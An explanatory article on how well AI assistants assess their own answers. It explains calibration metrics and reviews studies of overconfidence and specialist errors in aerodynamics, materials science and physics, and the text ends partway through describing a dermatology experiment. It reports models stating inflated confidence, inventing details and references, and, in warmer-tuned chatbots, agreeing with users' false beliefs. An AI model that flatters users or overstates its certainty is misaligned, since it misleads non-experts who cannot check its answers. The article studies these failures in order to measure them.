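# Whether AI assistants can judge the quality of their own answers in specialist fields

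## What it means for a model to judge its own answer

An AI assistant is a language model trained to answer users in conversation. Self-assessment is any signal the model gives about whether its own answer is right, such as a percentage, a review of the answer, or a refusal to answer. It matters most to non-experts, meaning users who cannot check an answer from their own knowledge of the field. An engineer can check a formula for the lift on a wing against a textbook, and a pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose, but a non-expert who gets a fluent reply has only the assistant's self-assessment to judge it by.

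Many people who ask chatbots about their health have no way to find out whether the answer is correct. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason and 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms. Of the health users, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful, but an answer can seem helpful without being correct. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 58% of adults who had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor. The other four in ten or so may have had only the answer to go on.

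### Producing an answer and assessing it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This produces a likely continuation, but no separate step compares the finished answer with the facts. Judging an answer is a different computation that takes a question and a finished answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

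In one formal sense, producing a correct answer is harder than judging one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned a language model into a classifier that sorts responses into valid and invalid ones by the probability the model gives them. They proved that the model's error rate when it writes is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when it sorts. This does not show that a model can check its own work well, because the proof uses invalid responses drawn at random from all possible errors, whereas a model reviewing its own answer has to catch an error it already gave a high probability.

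Experiments on the internal workings of models also suggest that answering and judging the answer are separate computations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the internal signals behind the confidence stated by Google's open model Gemma 3 27B carried information that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not explain.

It is less clear that a model has information about its own correctness that an outsider could not work out. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal state or another model's. On ordinary test sets the other model's state usually worked about as well, because the three small models in the study were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of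 mathematical ones. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, predictions from a model's own state were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be information about how hard a question is for models in general.

### Forms of self-assessment

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, in words or as a percentage, when a user or researcher asks for it. Researchers ask in several ways. For example, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked for a percentage and, separately, for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The model generates its reply as text, and the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant affects that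 reply.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer while writing them. For a question $q$ and an answer made up of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, it is the product

$$P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root. For example, four tokens at 0.9 each give a product of 0.66 and a fourth root of 0.9. Token probability also depends on wording. If "twice a day" and "every twelve hours" are equally likely, each phrase gets at most half the probability, even though both give the same dose. Users usually cannot see these probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero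 and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users have only the generated text to go by, and that a model's token probabilities can track correctness well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse.

In self-review, a model checks, grades or corrects an answer it wrote. The user, or the software around the model, feeds the answer back with an instruction, such as to look for mistakes or give a mark out of ten. The model then returns a verdict, a grade or a new answer, which can be worse than the original.

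Abstention means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". It turns a confidence into a yes-or-no decision, so it depends on a threshold as well as on the confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays only if $p - L(1-p) > 0$, that is, if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. Kalai and colleagues found that popular tests of language models usually have no such penalty, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

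Models seem to apply such a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The models' earlier confidence predicted when they would abstain. One of the models abstained less when the researchers strengthened its internal confidence signal and more when they weakened it. The researchers excluded a fifth model because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. If an assistant never says "I don't know", a reader cannot tell whether it has high confidence or a low threshold for answering.

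All these signals come from the model that gave the answer. An expert check, the judgment of a person qualified in the field, brings in outside knowledge and can find a false statement in an answer that reads well as a whole. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, experts rated analyses by four models. All four were satisfactory on relevance, justification and proposed solutions, but fabricated or inaccurate content appeared in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3. Testing a model's confidence also requires a record of which answers were right and wrong, and expert checks are one way to get it. Where a field has agreed solutions, a reference answer can be used instead of an expert check.

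### Calibration and discrimination

A test of confidence needs two numbers for each answer $i$: the confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the answers is right:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid p_i = p) = p.$$

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration describes groups of answers, so it does not identify which answers within a group are wrong. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall.

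Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

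A perfect score is 0. The score depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries, and it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Researchers therefore often report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus the share of right answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven models had an average confidence of 88% but got 79% of answers right, an overconfidence of 9 points.

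The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 40% adds 0.16. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that it is right. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an expected score of 0.1875 for random guessing on four-option questions with 25% confidence in every answer.

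AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that win. With ties counting half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}),$$

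where $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $p^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A reports 90% confidence every time. Model B reports 95% confidence on 60 answers and gets 57 of them right. It reports 40% confidence on the other 40 answers and gets 13 of them right.

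| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 73% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.119 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with a gap of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Model B has no gap in its 95% bin, since 57 of the 60 answers there, or 95%, are right. In its 40% bin, 32.5% of the answers are right, so the gap is 0.075. That bin holds 40 of the 100 answers, so Model B's ECE is 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03.

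For the Brier score, Model A has 70 right answers that contribute 0.01 each and 30 wrong ones that contribute 0.81 each, which makes 25 in total and 0.25 on average. Model B's total is

$$57(0.05)^2 + 3(0.95)^2 + 13(0.60)^2 + 27(0.40)^2 = 11.85,$$

or about 0.119 per answer.

AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives 2,100 pairs. With Model A every pair is a tie, and each tie counts as half, so the result is 0.5. With Model B the right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs. Another 522 pairs are ties, which add 261. The total is 1,800 out of 2,100, or 0.86.

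A user who can have an expert check 40 of the 100 answers is far better off with Model B. Its 40 low-confidence answers contain 27 of its 30 errors, so checking them leaves only 3 errors unchecked. Model A's confidence doesn't show which answers to check, and 40 picked at random would contain about 12 of its errors. Model B is also better if the models abstain below 75% confidence. Model A then answers all 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, while Model B answers 60 and gets 3 wrong. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3, Model A scores 70 − 90 = −20 and Model B scores 57 − 9 = 48. A test that counts only right answers would still rank Model A first, by 70 to 57.

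Neither calibration nor discrimination is enough alone. A model that reported 70% on all 100 answers would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5, because its reports would not distinguish weak answers from strong ones. If Model B reported 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 40%, the order of its answers would stay the same, and so would its AUROC of 0.86. But its ECE would rise to 0.25 and its Brier score to 0.25, the same as Model A's.

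Researchers disagree about whether it matters more that confidence scores are accurate or that they rank answers correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores what the numbers mean. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the scale of stated confidence is often off, while the order may still be informative. Which property matters more to users depends largely on how often they ask. Someone who asks the same assistant many questions, and finds out whether the answers were right, can learn that its answers at 90% confidence are often wrong. A person with a single question about a drug has no such record and needs the stated number to be accurate.

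Published accuracy figures do not distinguish between models like these, and developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Early evidence that models can predict their own correctness

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early test by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers mainly used raw language models, of up to 52 billion parameters, that had not been trained as assistants. A model wrote an answer, then was shown the question and its answer again and asked to label the answer true or false. The researchers took the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True), as its confidence. This method combines self-review with a token probability.

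For the largest models, answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Models of every size were also better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own.

The researchers then trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. On tasks not used in training, AUROC varied from 0.928 for arithmetic to 0.687 for writing short computer programs and 0.606 for story completion. The arithmetic predictions ranked questions well, but the probabilities themselves were inaccurate,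 with a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training improved that score to 0.042, while AUROC rose only to 0.987.

Kadavath and colleagues concluded that large models could partly predict whether their own answers were correct, but that this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question. Later sections report how well that finding holds for newer models and in specialist fields.

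## The errors that specialist answers contain

A specialist answer can be wrong even though every line of its working is correct. Suppose a user asks for the lift coefficient of a wing that meets the oncoming air at an angle of 5 degrees. The lift coefficient, $C_L$, is the lift divided by the wing's area and by the dynamic pressure of the air. The wing has an aspect ratio ($AR$) of 6, which for a rectangular wing means that its span is six times its depth from front to back. An assistant might answer with a well-known result for thin wing sections, in which $\alpha$ is the angle in radians:

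$$C_L = 2\pi\alpha = 2\pi \times 0.0873 \approx 0.55.$$

The conversion to radians and the multiplication are right, and the result has no units, as a coefficient should. But the formula describes two-dimensional flow, the flow past a wing of infinite span.

A real wing has tips. Air flows around them from the high-pressure underside to the top, and the vortices that trail behind push the air around the wing downwards. The wing therefore meets the air at a smaller angle than 5 degrees. If the lift along the span follows the shape of a half-ellipse, the angle shrinks by $C_L/(\pi AR)$. Putting the smaller angle into the same formula and solving for $C_L$ gives

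$$C_L = 2\pi\left(\alpha - \frac{C_L}{\pi AR}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_L = \frac{2\pi\alpha}{1 + 2/AR} = \frac{0.548}{1.333} \approx 0.41.$$

The effective angle is only 3.75 degrees, so the first answer overstates the lift by a third. An engineer who used that answer to size a wing would make the wing a quarter too small.

The wrong answer looks sound because its formula is real and 0.55 is an ordinary lift coefficient. The only clue to the error is that the answer doesn't use the aspect ratio or mention that it assumes two-dimensional flow, and a reader has to know that the aspect ratio matters to notice this.

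### Marking the method as well as the number

Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026), in *TPS-CalcBench*, looked for errors of this kind in hypersonic aerodynamics, the study of flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. Engineers use calculations from this field to design heat shields. The test, released in April 2026, has 420 tasks based on a graduate textbook, and an engineer can solve all of them without simulation software. In 170 of them, the model only has to put the given values into one formula. The 50 hardest need repeated or coupled calculations.

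The researchers graded each solution on two tracks. One track compared the final number with the reference answer. An error below 1% earned full credit, 1–10% earned 0.7, 10–50% earned 0.3, and anything larger earned nothing. The wing answer above, which is 33% too high, would earn 0.3.

The other track grades the reasoning. A model grader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, received the task, the reference solution and the model's full answer, and gave a score $s_i$ of 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions. The process score is

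$$S = 100 \times \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,\frac{s_i}{2},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Choice of formula has the largest weight, 0.20. Reading the given values, consistent units and correct arithmetic have 0.15 each. Physical plausibility, interpretation and clarity have 0.10 each, and stating the assumptions has 0.05. An expert also scored 62 of the solutions. The grader agreed with the expert fairly well on the choice of formula but was more lenient on plausibility, and the researchers put the uncertainty in the process scores at 3 to 5 points.

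The models date from the second half of 2025 and early 2026. The abstract gives 13 models and a range of process scores from 12.6 to 87.9, while the detailed results list 12 models, with a lowest score of 12.85. Five of them show the spread:

| Model (release) | Process score | Number within 1% | Number off by 50% or more, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 87.9 | 51.9% | 9.3% |
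| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 79.8 | 47.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 77.7 | 41.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (December 2025) | 42.0 | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (December 2025) | 12.9 | 0.0% | 85.7% |

In one task, a check of the conclusion alone would have passed both a flawed proof and a sound one. The task was to prove that, at very high speeds, the pressure coefficient on a body no longer depends on the Mach number (the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). GPT-5.2 reached the required conclusion with neat algebra but, as with the wing, applied a correct theory to the wrong case. It started from a theory of small disturbances that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds, and the grader gave it 20 points out of 100. GLM-5 started from the hypersonic theory, reached the same conclusion and got 100.

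It is harder to tell how often models reach a good number by bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues counted answers that were within 10% of the reference but had a process score below 70. These made up 9.5% to 14.3% of the scored answers of six models, and 12.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers describe them as right answers with "wrong/opaque reasoning", but the count doesn't isolate wrong formulas. It leaves out a solution that loses all its marks for the formula and none elsewhere, because that solution still scores 80. It could also include a solution that uses the right formula but explains too little.

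The grader's error labels show the errors more directly, although many of its reports were cut off before they listed any. Choosing the wrong formula was the most common error, at about 18% of the labels. Invented or misplaced content made up about 14%. In one task, gas enters the airflow through a porous wall. GLM-5 mistook this for a soil mechanics problem and derived the law for groundwater flow, while Claude Opus 4.5 used equations for a fuel injector. These equations are standard in those other fields, so looking them up would not reveal the mistake.

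Better arithmetic would not remove most of these errors. Access to a calculator raised the process score of GPT-5.2 by 2.1 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) by 2.7, but the marks for choice of formula did not change. A page of common formulas helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more, raising its score by 5 points.

Stating assumptions was the weakest dimension for every model with published scores on it. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.63 out of 2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.91. Stated assumptions matter more than the dimension's small weight suggests, because a line such as "this assumes a wing of infinite span" would give even a non-expert something to ask about.

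A model can also score well on average but poorly in a subfield. GPT-5.2 scored 93 on the simple Newtonian theory of surface pressure, which textbooks cover widely, but 12 on viscous interaction, the specialist topic of how the slow layer of air near a surface changes the flow outside it. A user who had checked the model on the first topic would have had good reason to trust it and then been badly misled on the second.

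### Types of error in materials science

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, sorted the errors in another technical field, materials science. Their test, first released in October 2025, has 1,340 questions from ten university textbooks. Each answer is a number or a formula, and a number counts as right if it is within 5% of the correct value. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) scored highest at 75.2%, followed by GPT-5 (August 2025) at 75.0%, so even these models got about one question in four wrong.

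By reading wrong answers, the researchers arrived at five types of error:

- misunderstanding the problem
- gaps in knowledge of the field
- a flawed strategy for solving the problem
- mistakes in calculation
- hallucinated content, meaning material the model made up.

They then had a language model label the first error in each wrong answer from five models that answer without reasoning at length first, including GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The main causes were gaps in knowledge, mistakes in calculation and misunderstood problems, while hallucinated content was less common. These types overlap. The wing answer could count as a misunderstood problem, because it ignores a given value, or as a gap in knowledge.

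The type of error affects how wrong an answer looks. One question asks how strong a steel must be for use in a spring. The steel has to store 2.07 MPa of elastic energy per unit volume ($U$) and has a stiffness ($E$) of 207 GPa. The required yield strength, the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, is

$$\sigma_y = \sqrt{2UE} = \sqrt{2 \times 2.07 \times 207{,}000} \approx 926\ \text{MPa}.$$

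If a model forgot to convert gigapascals to megapascals, it would get 29 MPa, which is far too weak for steel. If it left out the 2 in the formula, it would get 655 MPa, which wouldn't look odd because it is a normal strength for an alloy steel. The unit error is larger but much easier to catch.

Running calculations as computer code reduced numerical errors for all five models, but overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points at best and did not improve for GPT-4.1. This fits the result of the calculator test in hypersonics.

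Questions with images added a different source of error, which was misreading the figure. Zhang and colleagues examined 781 errors on such questions and attributed 68.9% of them to this. GPT-5 scored highest on the 315 questions with images, at 53.0%. Accuracy was lowest, at 26.8%, on questions about plots of mechanical behaviour. If a model misreads a temperature on a phase diagram, for example, the rest of its working can still be correct, so a reader has to check the figure to find the error.

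### Numbers that are precise, repeatable and wrong

A user who doubts an answer might ask again and take a matching answer as a good sign. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, March 2026) shows why this can fail for numbers. The study tested 25 models, from Llama 2 (July 2023) to GPT-4.1 (April 2025). Two of the four tasks asked for a number: a material's band gap (the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current) and its dielectric constant (which describes how it responds to an electric field). The other two asked for words: the type of crystal a compound forms, and the missing item in a statement, such as one linking a material to one of its properties.

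The researchers put each question to a model ten times and measured how much its answers varied with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the ten runs that gave answer $i$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. Ten different answers have an entropy of about 2.3, using natural logarithms.

On the tasks with words, the models' answers varied a lot and were mostly wrong, so high entropy was a useful warning. Models without extra training on the task got 2–6% of the missing items and 13–39% of the crystal types right. On the tasks with numbers, the same models often gave nearly the same answer each time, but those answers were still far from the true values. The root-mean-square error for band gaps was 1.3 electronvolts for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 for one version of Llama 2. For comparison, silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts.

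Repetition misses these errors because every run draws on the same model. For ten answers $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ with average $\bar{x}$, and a true value $t$, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(x_j - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(x_j - \bar{x})^2.$$

The last term is the scatter of the answers around their average, and asking the same question repeatedly measures only this part. The term before it is the distance between that average and the truth, which nobody can calculate without knowing $t$. If a model answers 3.2 electronvolts ten times for a material whose band gap is 1.9, the entropy of its answers is 0 and its error is 1.3 electronvolts. Resampling, a common remedy for unreliable answers, would not reveal this error.

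Some of the repeatability came from the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, a low value that strongly favours the most likely token. Suppose a model gives one number a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the two differ in a single token. At a temperature of 0.1, it will produce the first number about 98% of the time, and all ten runs will agree more than 80% of the time. Low entropy at this setting can therefore hide uncertainty in the model's probabilities. However, the setting cannot fully explain the repeatability, because the models gave varied answers on the tasks with words at the same temperature.

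The questions also encouraged falsely precise answers because they gave only a chemical formula, and these properties depend on crystal structure and processing too. Carbon, for instance, is an insulator as diamond and a conductor as graphite. A careful answer would include a range or a question about which form the user means.

Training the models on the numerical tasks made them more accurate but did not make entropy a better guide to accuracy. The lowest typical error for band gaps fell to 0.70 electronvolts. GPT-4o's band gap predictions improved while their entropy nearly doubled. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that entropy on these tasks partly reflects how consistently a model formats its numbers. Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are, so 3.1 and 3.2 count as two different answers, just as 3.1 and 8 do.

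A model that gives consistent answers within a day can still change its answers over months. The researchers put the same band gap questions to several GPT models over 18 months, and GPT-4o's typical error deviated from its average by up to 43%. They traced this to a change in the online version of the model in November 2024. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may well predict band gaps better, but any model's error can be split into the scatter of its answers and their distance from the truth.

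### Omissions, outdated claims and false details

Many specialist questions can't be answered with a single number. An answer to such a question can mislead by leaving something out, or by including one false detail in an otherwise reasonable account. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) studied questions of this kind about cuprates, a family of copper-containing materials. Some cuprates conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, which is high for a superconductor, and physicists still disagree about why.

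A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions, and the researchers collected answers from six systems in December 2024. Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, list them. GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. Google's NotebookLM and a custom-built system worked from a selected library of 1,726 sources. Nine experts graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written them, each taking a share of the questions, and two graded the images. They gave 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) for each of the following:

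- balance between competing views
- completeness of the experimental facts
- brevity
- support from evidence
- relevance of images, for the two systems that regularly supplied them.

NotebookLM scored significantly higher than all five other systems on completeness, balance and evidence. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, but blind grading limits the risk of bias. The custom system had the same selected library as NotebookLM but was not significantly different from the four web-based systems on completeness, so a selected library did not guarantee a better answer.

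All six systems gave satisfactory answers when asked for a definite number, the composition at which one cuprate changes its electronic structure. They did worse when an answer had to combine different kinds of experiment. One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero that might explain their behaviour. The experts listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should contain, and the best answers covered only a few. Some of the papers they missed were in the library but did not use the words "quantum critical point", so the systems failed to connect them with the question. Such an answer can contain only true statements and still give a non-expert a poor idea of how strong the evidence is.

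NotebookLM's answer to another question, about pairing symmetry, contained several errors. Pairing symmetry describes how the pairing between electrons varies with direction. The answer's main conclusion was correct: the evidence favours a pattern called d-wave. But it also cited neutron scattering as evidence for a different pattern. The experts marked this as false because neutron scattering does not measure pairing symmetry and none of the answer's listed sources mentions the technique. The answer also repeated an early claim about some cuprates that later papers in the library had overturned, and two of its references had nothing to do with cuprates. Each of these statements reads like ordinary scientific writing, with a method, a material and a citation.

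The grading scheme had no separate mark for false statements, so the scores do not show how common these errors were. Guo and colleagues reported these errors in comments instead. They also found that the systems mixed speculation with accepted results and tended to use an authoritative tone throughout. The systems in the study are two years old, and some of the experts noticed better text from newer models before the paper appeared.

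Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed list of errors in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*. They had scientists judge answers to questions about the scientists' own papers, so the judges knew the material thoroughly. The team developed a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers, then tested the list with ten more scientists recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center.

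All ten found answers that misinterpreted their papers. Eight found answers with the right general idea but wrong details, and five found answers that contradicted themselves. In one misinterpretation, the system reported differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, while the paper gave a range of 1–14%. 16% is close enough to 14% to look right to anyone who has not just read the paper.

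In another answer, one error led to others. A scientist asked about "BVI noise", the sound made when a helicopter's rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. In helicopter research, BVI stands for "blade–vortex interaction", but the system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem". It then gave an explanation that was consistent with this misreading but used terms for the wrong kind of sound source. Other answers invented details that readers could easily check but few would, such as references to page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

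Some answers were accurate but left out important information. When asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use, the system described one test correctly but omitted the main one, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. Only someone who knew the project's history could tell that the main test was missing.

The study is better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of their frequency. Its system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from December 2023 that ran on the researchers' own computers. A current assistant would probably make fewer of these errors, and the error rate in this study is not a fair measure of its performance.

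### From multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones

Published test scores often come from multiple-choice questions, while people usually ask assistants open-ended ones. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, compared models' performance on the two kinds of question in its own field. According to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, 94 experts produced more than 2,100 questions and answers for the test. Models answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search, and finally wrote their own short answers to some of the questions with the options removed (EPRI, 2026).

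Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, EPRI reports. On open-ended questions at expert level, the top models scored only about 46–71%. Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give results for four models, with harder questions counting for more:

| Model (release) | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
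|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 88% | 88% | 52% |

With web search, the four models scored about the same on the easier multiple-choice questions but differed by up to 15 points on open-ended ones.

Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If each question had four options, a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88%, which accounts for only 4 points. The options probably also help by showing what kind of quantity the answer should be and by ruling out results that are not on the list. If the options for the wing at the start of this section were 0.21, 0.41, 0.82 and 1.10, a model that calculated 0.55 would find no match and might try another formula, whereas without options it would answer 0.55.

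However, the change in format may not explain the whole drop. EPRI rewrote only some of the questions as open-ended ones, so the two sets differed, and short written answers are harder to mark consistently than multiple-choice answers.

All the models in the table are from 2025, so their scores do not describe the assistants now in use. EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which is updated as EPRI tests new models, still lists lower accuracy on open-ended answers and on expert-level questions among its main findings. For work that affects safety or compliance, EPRI Journal advises electricity companies to have an engineer or other expert review what a model writes.

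## Why non-experts do not notice the errors

A lift coefficient of 0.55 looks as plausible as the correct 0.41 to a reader who has never studied wings. Such a reader has to judge the answer by features anyone can see, such as clear prose, detail and a confident tone. A person who explains a drug's side effects fluently and in detail has usually studied them, because few people can write that way about a subject they don't know. But a language model writes fluently about almost any subject, including those it gets wrong.

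### What fluency is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reader should learn from fluency. If $F$ means that an answer is fluent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid F)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(F\mid \text{right})}{P(F\mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The last factor is the ratio of how often right answers are fluent to how often wrong answers are. Suppose 70% of answers to a type of question are right, which is odds of 7 to 3. If right answers from human writers are three times as likely to be fluent as wrong ones, the odds that a fluent answer is right rise to 7 to 1, or about 88%. If a model's right and wrong answers are equally fluent, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. A reader who treats the model's fluency as they would a person's then overestimates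 the probability by about 18 points. The same reasoning applies to detail and tone.

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The first system's eloquence made up for any credibility it lost through its errors.

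A conversational manner can have a similar effect. Many people start out sceptical of machines because they think they lack human intuition and judgment. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which this scepticism weakened as the chatbot became more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar points out that a chatbot's reply seems tailored because it fits the user's exact question. Tools for verifying the information restored some of the scepticism.

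A friendly tone can even come with lower accuracy. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute evaluated more than 400,000 responses and found that chatbots trained to sound warmer made 10% to 30% more mistakes on matters such as medical advice and conspiracy claims, and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. Users therefore have a reason to trust a warm version of a chatbot less than a neutral version of the same chatbot.

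Not every experiment finds that style matters. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, tested 606 people and found that neither human-like language nor stated uncertainty significantly changed their trust. The uncertainty result is a problem for self-assessment, because an assistant's warning is useful only if readers act on it. But trust ratings are an indirect measure of whether they do, since someone can rate a chatbot as untrustworthy and still follow its advice because they have nothing better.

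### Lay people with a wrong diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to wrong advice. The researchers showed photographs of skin to 623 people without medical training and asked whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the biomedical informatics department where the lead author works.

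Each participant judged 12 photographs, half of them melanomas, and judged each one twice, with and without AI help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2 for every participant. The diagnosis itself came from an image classifier, a program trained to sort pictures into categories. The researchers then assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help:

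- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the diagnosis
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can process images.

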